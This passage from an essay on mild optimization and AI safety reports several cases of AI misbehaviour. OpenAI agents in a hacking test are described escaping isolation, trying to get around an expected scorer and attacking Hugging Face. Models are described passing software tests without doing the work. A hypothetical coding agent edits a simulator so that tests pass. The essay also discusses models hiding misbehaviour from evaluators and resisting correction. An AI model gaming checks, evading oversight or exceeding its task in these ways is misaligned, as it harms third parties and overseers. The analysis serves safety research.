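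METR warned that if later models misbehave much less, they might have learned to avoid detection. This warning applies to every test in this section. GPT-5.6 Sol already reasoned about the environment in which METR was evaluating it. A model might not exploit a bug in a game because it recognizes the game as a test, and its record would look the same as a mild agent's.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

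In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skill. Early reports, including one by The Decoder, said the agents' motive was to steal the test's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked.

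Each agent had to break into a piece of software and bring back a short string of data as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw they specified. Agents with such tasks found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the proof without breaking in. That would have been enough to pass, but they had read the paper describing the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the proof. OpenAI had not built such a check, but the agents spent the next few days looking for ways around one. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

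This is the closest real event to the agent that makes 1,000 paperclips and then uses every available resource to make sure of the count. The agents had an answer that would have passed, and most of their further effort came from doubt about whether it would. But the paperclip agent is almost certain that it has succeeded, whereas these agents expected the scorer to reject them, so a satisficer with a modest threshold would also have kept trying. The agents lacked a limit on the means they would use. They joined the attack even though they recognized that it was unethical and outside their task.

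Some of the agents' behavior doesn't fit with pursuing only their own scores. Several risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the group information, and METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some may have given up little by helping, since agents that recruited volunteers looked for ones with little of their budget left.

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say where these dispositions came from. The broken tasks gave the agents a reason to look for cheats, but they don't explain why an agent would attack another company instead of reporting that it was stuck. OpenAI called the main model involved "highly persistent", so training may have rewarded persistence. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose in training, and METR couldn't query the main model. METR also used AI systems to analyze most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts,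 and those systems were often unreliable.

### Giving an agent a reason to stop

Among remedies with measured results, the easiest is to give the agent an acceptable way to stop without finishing the task. GPT-5 cheated far less when it could stop and call a human, and a similar option might have helped agents that were given impossible hacking tasks. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, and it works only if the agent accepts stopping as a proper way to end the task.

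Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, suggest looking at the goals that training instills. They suspect that developers add up a model's objectives, so that ten units of one good count the same as five units each of two. If each objective instead had diminishing returns, a model would do better by balancing them. They also point to Pihlakas's argument for goals with a best range, beyond which more is worse. Such goals would remove an agent's reason to produce more, but not its reason to make more certain that it meets the goal. An agent that wants a room at exactly 20 degrees gains nothing from 25, but it may still build and guard a spare heater in case the first one fails.

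A 2026 proposal, usually called satiation, assumes that training has already left an AI with an unintended desire, such as one for high reward, that takes few resources to satisfy. Developers would give the AI nearly everything it wants as long as they don't catch it undermining their control, and a little more for good work.

Suppose an AI values its payment on a scale from 0 to 1 and is given an impossible task. Under ordinary scoring, an honest failure earns 0. Breaking out of the test environment has a 30% chance of an undetected pass, which earns 1, so breaking out is worth 0.3 on average and the AI does it. If the developers instead pay 0.95 for any honest attempt, the AI gains by breaking out only if its chance of getting away with it is above 95%. That threshold falls to 76% if the AI thinks there is only an 80% chance that the developers will keep their promise.

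To find the right payment, the developers would offer the AI choices between a guaranteed payment and a gamble on similar tasks. This assumes the AI reveals what it wants. In an informal trial, Claude Opus 4.6 denied having such preferences. In one of two conversations it accepted a charity donation as its payment, and in the other it refused to choose.

Satiation doesn't turn a maximizer into a mild optimizer. With a bonus for quality, an AI that maximizes its payment still prefers 0.9999 to 0.999, and it will still take any extreme step that carries no risk of being caught. But it now has a lot to lose, so small gains no longer justify risky steps. The proposal compares the AI's wish to hunger, and the result would be milder if the wish actually faded once satisfied, as hunger does.

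In that case the AI might also try less hard, which the author lists as a main drawback. The desire for reward may be what keeps a model working after its code has failed the tests for the tenth time. A little extra training might restore the effort, but it might also leave the AI unsatisfied with the easily supplied reward, and the author concedes that safety and trying hard may fundamentally conflict. Mild optimization aims for some loss of effort, but it is difficult to make a model ease off only after its result is good enough, rather than give up while its code is still broken.

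Satisfying one motive also gives the others more influence. This could improve an AI's work on tasks that nobody can check if its remaining motivation is to be helpful, but it could also let a desire for power control the AI's behavior. The author would therefore want evidence that the AI has no such desire before relying on the method, and does not expect it to work for systems vastly more powerful than people.

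## Whether hard, valuable tasks need dangerous amounts of optimization

A quantilizer can paint a car safely because ordinary painters nearly always succeed. But people want advanced AI mostly for jobs where ordinary plans usually fail, such as curing a disease. These jobs require a mild agent to depart much further from ordinary behavior. Whether a quantilizer can do so safely depends on how rare disasters are compared with successes among ordinary plans.

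### Success rates and harm rates

Let $p$ be the fraction of plans in the base distribution that complete the task, and let $s$ be the probability of success that the designers want. If the score ranks the successful plans first, a quantilizer chooses one of them with probability $p/q$, so the designers need

$$q = \frac{p}{s}$$

By the $1/q$ bound, a harm that occurs in a fraction $h$ of ordinary plans then has a probability of at most $hs/p$.

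Suppose one ordinary plan in a million would cure the disease, and the designers want a 90% chance of a cure. They have to set $q$ at about 1.1 in a million, so any plan can become up to 900,000 times as likely as before. If one ordinary plan in a billion is catastrophic, the chance of catastrophe is at most 0.0009, or about one in 1,100. If one in 100,000 is catastrophic, the formula gives an upper bound of 9, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

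| Ordinary plans that succeed | Bound if one plan in a billion is harmful | Bound if one plan in 100,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000009% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0009% | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.09% | none |
| 1 in a billion | 90% | none |

Even when the bound guarantees nothing, a catastrophe may not happen, because the bound covers only the worst case. If harm were unrelated to success, harmful plans would be no more common among the chosen plans than among ordinary ones. The risk therefore depends mostly on what share of working plans are harmful. If one working cure in ten would also release a dangerous virus, a quantilizer with a 90% chance of success has a 9% chance of releasing it. Raising $q$ would lower both chances by the same factor.

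Designers would also struggle to confirm that $h$ is small enough. To be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in a billion is harmful, they would have to examine about three billion plans and find none harmful. In general, keeping the bound at 0.1% with a 90% chance of success requires about 2,700 times as many harmless samples as it takes, on average, to find one plan that works. They would also have to recognize harmful plans without carrying them out.

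### Splitting a task into steps

A combination lock with six wheels of ten digits has a million combinations. Someone who can only test whole combinations will need about 500,000 tries on average. If each wheel clicks at the correct digit, 60 tries are always enough. Splitting a hard task into steps can save a similar amount of search, but only if someone can tell after each step whether it was right.

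Suppose the cure takes six steps, and ordinary work succeeds at each one 10% of the time. To finish with a probability of 90%, an agent must succeed at each step about 98.3% of the time, so it needs a $q$ of about 0.102 at each step and can make an action up to 9.8 times as likely. In an agent that plans in stages, these factors multiply, giving about 900,000 over six steps. A harm that builds up over all six steps can therefore become up to 900,000 times as likely, the same limit as if the task had not been split.

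Checks by outsiders between the steps can change this. Suppose people inspect the result of each step, undo anything suspicious and give the agent a starting point as safe as those in ordinary work. Each step is then at most 9.8 times as likely as usual to cause harm, and the risks of the six steps add instead of multiplying. If each step has a one-in-ten-million chance of harm in ordinary work, the total risk is at most about 0.0006%. If a quantilizer chose a whole six-step plan at once, the bound for the same harms would be 54%.

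This depends on the inspectors noticing what matters. A disastrous plan made of ordinary-looking steps, such as opening an account and then renting a server, would pass if the inspectors checked each step alone. Some steps can't be undone. The agent may also try many versions of a step and keep the one most likely to satisfy the inspectors, so their approval becomes another proxy.

Many hard tasks also give no signal when a step is right. A researcher can pursue a reasonable hypothesis about a disease for years before anyone learns that it was wrong. An agent working on such a task has to make several rare choices in a row without feedback, and outside checks can't restore a safe starting point because nobody knows what a good partial result looks like.

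### How much designers would have to specify

Designers would not need to limit an agent's optimization if its objective were safe to maximize. Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information such an objective would need, starting from a precise definition of catastrophe.

In Marklund and colleagues' model, true rewards run from −1 to 1. The contemporary value $V_0$ is the best average reward from a policy that contains no information about the world or the designers' wishes, such as that of a robot with an untrained network. The primordial value $\bar V$ is the average true reward when an agent that knows the world perfectly maximizes the best objective anyone could choose without information about the world or the designers' wishes. They expect $\bar V$ and the standard deviation $\bar\sigma$ of that reward to be near zero, and $V_0$ to be well above them. They count an average reward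 as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it does nothing, the utility company keeps the value it already has. If it acts at random, it will struggle to get even one change accepted. But suppose a very capable agent has to reduce outages and keep passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. Designers could patch this failure after noticing it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

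Marklund and colleagues prove that an objective which avoids catastrophe must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p_{att}}\; D_{KL}\!\left(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\right)$$

bits of information about what the designers want. The divergence here is between two coins that land heads with the two probabilities shown. The other factor depends on attainability, the chance that a capable agent aiming for one exact outcome could bring it about, averaged over the worlds it might be in. $p_{att}$ is the highest attainability of any outcome. When it is low, a designer who describes one good outcome has probably described one the agent can't reach, so the objective has to cover roughly $1/p_{att}$ alternatives.

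With $V^\dagger$ at 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ at 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If $p_{att}$ is one in a million, the objective needs 2.3 million bits, about eight times as many as the labels on 300,000 human comparisons can hold. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent, where specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the list of alternatives might contain millions or billions of entries.

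The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. An agent could then know that a world with a pink car is good and still have no evidence about the same world with the car parked a meter to the left. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, which groups outcomes that have the same reward and uses the attainability of the whole group instead of that of a single outcome. They argue that the required information would still be enormous, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case they analyze, the agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none.

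That assumption is doubtful for the group a mild agent needs most, the worlds much like today's except that one small job is done. An agent can nearly always reach some world in this group, even if it can hardly ever reach a particular one. If it could reach the group 90% of the time, the minimum in the example would fall to 2.6 bits. Designers would still need a description of the group that no bad world fits. But the theorem is a stronger warning about tasks that require an unfamiliar outcome than about tasks like painting a car.

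### Some optimization beats none, but by how much?

Marklund and colleagues also prove a result in favor of limited optimization, called Goldilocks' Law. They start with an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and reweight it exponentially by the proxy score, as in the video game table, with $\lambda$ as the optimization pressure. However little information the designers can supply, some proxy containing no more than that amount gives a better average result than $V_0$ at some $\lambda$ above zero. The theorem requires only that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some of the starting policies might turn out better than others.

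The proof covers only the start of optimization. Its proxy is a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the average result initially improves at a rate equal to the scaling factor times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough amount of optimization must help.

The improvement could be negligible. Suppose there are two starting policies, one worth 0.6 and the other 0.4, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing at random gives 0.5 on average. If the proxy is 1% of the true reward plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, choosing the policy with the higher proxy score gives about 0.5001 on average. The theorem holds here, but the gain is too small to justify building an agent.

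A designer who wants the one-in-a-million cure needs to know how far $\lambda$ can rise before results get worse. Raising the cure's probability to 90% takes a divergence of at least 17.5 bits from the starting mixture. At that point the average result might still be improving, or it might already be worse than doing nothing, and Marklund and colleagues' theorems don't settle which. The theorems do suggest that updating the objective while the agent works, through feedback on its actions and questions it asks the designers, would reduce the need for a limit. This would suit a task that people can supervise step by step.

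### The argument that the work itself is dangerous

Yudkowsky has argued that the most valuable plans require more optimization than is safe. He explained why in written conversations in September 2021 with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, who disagreed with him about whether AI could do extremely useful intellectual work before it became dangerous.

In reply to one of Ngo's suggestions, Yudkowsky argued that the danger depends on how hard an agent has to work to find a plan. A one-line program that prints an instruction to Ngo to save the world is safe but useless, because anyone could have thought of that plan. If a plan is valuable because people couldn't find it, then whatever found it had to understand many complicated parts of the world and work out a path through them to a particular result. If the result it aimed for was even slightly wrong, the same ability would lead to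 an outcome nobody wanted.

Ngo proposed separating planning from acting. A system could work out what would succeed in a hypothetical situation and write it down, without trying to make anything happen. Yudkowsky agreed that this design was coherent and might be somewhat safer, but he objected that someone could describe the real world as the hypothetical situation and carry out the plan with one more line of code. Some plans that would kill the operators in the hypothetical situation might also kill them in the real one. He thought the danger came from the strength of the search, whatever the details of the planning.

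In terms of the rates above, the claim is that $p$ is tiny for the plans that matter and that a non-negligible share of working plans are harmful. Choosing at random among the working plans would then offer little protection.

Yudkowsky also expected an AI that learned valuable skills to gain dangerous ones too. Designers might train a system to refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't produce an expert driver of red cars that is unable to drive blue ones, because the skills have too much in common. His main evidence is that evolution selected our ancestors for skills such as chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains could also design nuclear power plants.

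*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) makes a similar argument about AI that could greatly speed up new science, on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Such research meets many new and varied obstacles, and Barnett and Gillen argue that a system able to overcome them will act much like an agent that chooses its actions to bring about particular outcomes. They expect it to pursue unwanted goals by default, even if its developers take significant countermeasures. Jeremy Gillen also proposed the scheme that lets an agent optimize harder as the evidence about its goal improves, so he is pessimistic about what happens by default, not about whether mild optimization is possible in principle.

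Yudkowsky was also making a claim about defaults. He repeatedly corrected Ngo's summaries to clarify that he was describing what the easiest training methods would probably produce, not what was possible in principle.

He also counted a task as valuable only if it could prevent everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI, though he said he used it only to show how powerful the AI would need to be. He thought safety was easy without that power, and said he could build "a very safe rock" if a rock could save the world. Designing a better battery takes a much less powerful AI than melting every GPU, so someone could accept most of his argument and still expect mild agents to be useful.

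### Narrower systems and shorter plans

Ngo replied that human minds are a poor guide to which abilities have to occur together. Humans evolved to survive all day in a harsh environment among rivals. Genes carry so little knowledge that each generation had to relearn what its parents knew, which rewarded general learning. Evolution hardly selected for scientific ability. An AI trained mainly to answer questions might therefore become much better than people at research while remaining bad at pursuing goals over long periods.

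He imagined an agent trained on experiments that last hours or days. It would reason very well over that time but forget what it was doing after a week or a month. The length of time it stayed coherent would work like a mildness parameter. Yudkowsky's own list of precautions similarly included limiting a setting such as the attention window (how much text a model can consider at once), raising it slowly and going no further than the task requires. He didn't think such precautions were enough. By his recollection, the language model Transformer-XL had trained on about 380 tokens and then handled about 4,000, so a limit in training may not limit the trained system.

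Ngo's scenario also requires developers not to train agents for long tasks, but they have strong commercial reasons to train them for such tasks. In June 2026, METR's lowest estimate of the length of task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete was already about 11 hours.

Ngo then asked whether training could produce a system that spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time working out how to kill its operators, and that the share would have to be so small that the system never finished the thought. A large search makes his answer more convincing, since 1% of a million candidate plans is 10,000 plans.

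Narrow systems are better evidence for Ngo's side. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins without general intelligence, and Yudkowsky admitted that in 2008 he could not have predicted that such a limited system would do this by 2021. He said people might safely use the next AlphaFold to design nanomachines if that required nothing different in kind, but he doubted that this condition held. One of the more plausible miracles he could name was a nanoengineering system that relied on many shallow patterns and never learned enough to understand the wider world, but he expected general ability to come first.

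Designers might also divide a project, such as finding a cure for a disease, among narrow services. One system could predict protein structures, another could search the literature and a third could schedule laboratory machines. Each would need only a modest departure from ordinary behavior, and none would control the whole project. But someone has to decide what to ask each service. Scientists can do this when they already know which steps lead to a cure. If they don't, the system that coordinates the services has to work out the steps, which makes it the general planner the designers were trying to avoid.

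A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Without fundamental advances* raised a different objection, about goals rather than skills. The commenter doubted that a capable agent must combine a fixed goal with fixed constraints. Its goals and constraints could instead refer to concepts that it keeps refining, partly through human feedback, so the constraints might improve as the agent becomes more capable. However, the agent would have to keep accepting corrections, and an agent strongly committed to an outcome may have reasons to resist them.

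### Answers that are easy to check

Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to agreement on mathematics. Yudkowsky thought that a fairly shallow system might be able to find a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a difficult claim in number theory, by combining a huge store of memorized patterns with very deep search. He wasn't certain, but nothing he believed about intelligence ruled it out. If such a proof alone could save the world, he would have made building that system his first priority.

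He gave several reasons why science is harder to do safely than theorem proving. People have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. An AI scientist has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it. It also has to design experiments, which means choosing actions for their consequences. An AI that only analyzed data from a particle collider that people had built and run would be more dangerous than a theorem prover, but perhaps less dangerous than an active AI scientist.

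A dependable check matters more as the task gets harder. Suppose the designers draw plans at random and keep the first one that passes a check. A fraction $p$ of the plans are good, and all of these pass. The check also mistakenly passes a fraction $e$ of the bad ones. The share of accepted plans that are good is then

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e}$$

If one plan in 100 is good and the check passes 5% of the bad ones, only 17% of accepted plans are good. To raise that to 90%, the check's error rate must be about a ninth of the fraction of plans that are good. If only one plan in a million is good, the check can pass at most about one bad plan in nine million. Human reviewers of research are very unlikely to be that reliable. A program that checks formal proofs might be, because it would accept an invalid proof only if it had a bug.

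Gillen discussed a proposal for supervised research in which one generation of AI does some research, people check it carefully with help from other AI systems, and the approved work becomes training data for the next generation. He guessed that this help might make evaluations 20% more accurate than those of a team of people trying very hard on their own, which he thought was far from enough. The formula supports his conclusion when good plans are rare. If the help reduced the error rate from 5% to 4%, the share of good plans among those accepted would rise only from 17% to 20%.

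When a check is reliable, designers can also keep optimization low most of the time by using the rule that Sun and colleagues tested, which starts at low effort and searches harder only if the first attempt fails the check. But a check that confirms success may miss harm. For example, a cure could work in every patient and also cause damage that nobody measured.

### Mathematics and software in 2026

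By 2026, mathematics had become a test of this argument. In October, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors.

This shows that a very strong search can produce hard, valuable results without anyone trusting the system that found them. Yudkowsky had already named formal proofs as the likely exception, so it doesn't refute him. Nor does it confirm Ngo's view, since outsiders don't know how OpenAI trained the model or what else it can do. A machine-checked proof shows only that the formal statement is true, and a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement matches its title.

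Software is less safe because its checks are weaker. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Code is usually tested or reviewed before it is merged into a shared codebase, and engineers can normally reverse the change later, so the figure is some evidence that supervised work in small steps can be useful. But Anthropic was reporting on its own work, and the figure doesn't show how difficult the changes were or how closely anyone examined them.

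Capable models also pass software tests without doing the work, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when METR evaluated it. Automatic scoring that counted every cheat as a success would have greatly overstated what the model could do.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows another limit of relying on checkable answers. OpenAI's agents did the damage while looking for a way to satisfy the scorer, so a perfect check on their final answer would not have stopped them. An estimate of $h$ therefore has to include everything an agent can do while it works, as well as its final answer. A theorem prover that can only write proof steps has almost no way to do harm, while an agent with an internet connection has many.

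None of these cases involved a quantilizer or another deliberately mild agent. In mathematics especially, the safety came from a narrow task and a reliable way to check the results, which is different from limiting how hard the system searches. Curing a disease would be a much broader task, with results that are much harder to check. Researchers would have to run experiments, buy materials and treat patients. They might wait years for a result, and they could not undo some mistakes.

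They could still move part of the work into a confined domain. A system might search a million molecules on a computer and give chemists the ten best to make and test. However hard it searched, its only output would be a list of molecules. But the chemists would need to test those ten for more than the property the system had optimized, because a search that large could find a molecule that scored well for the wrong reason and was also toxic.
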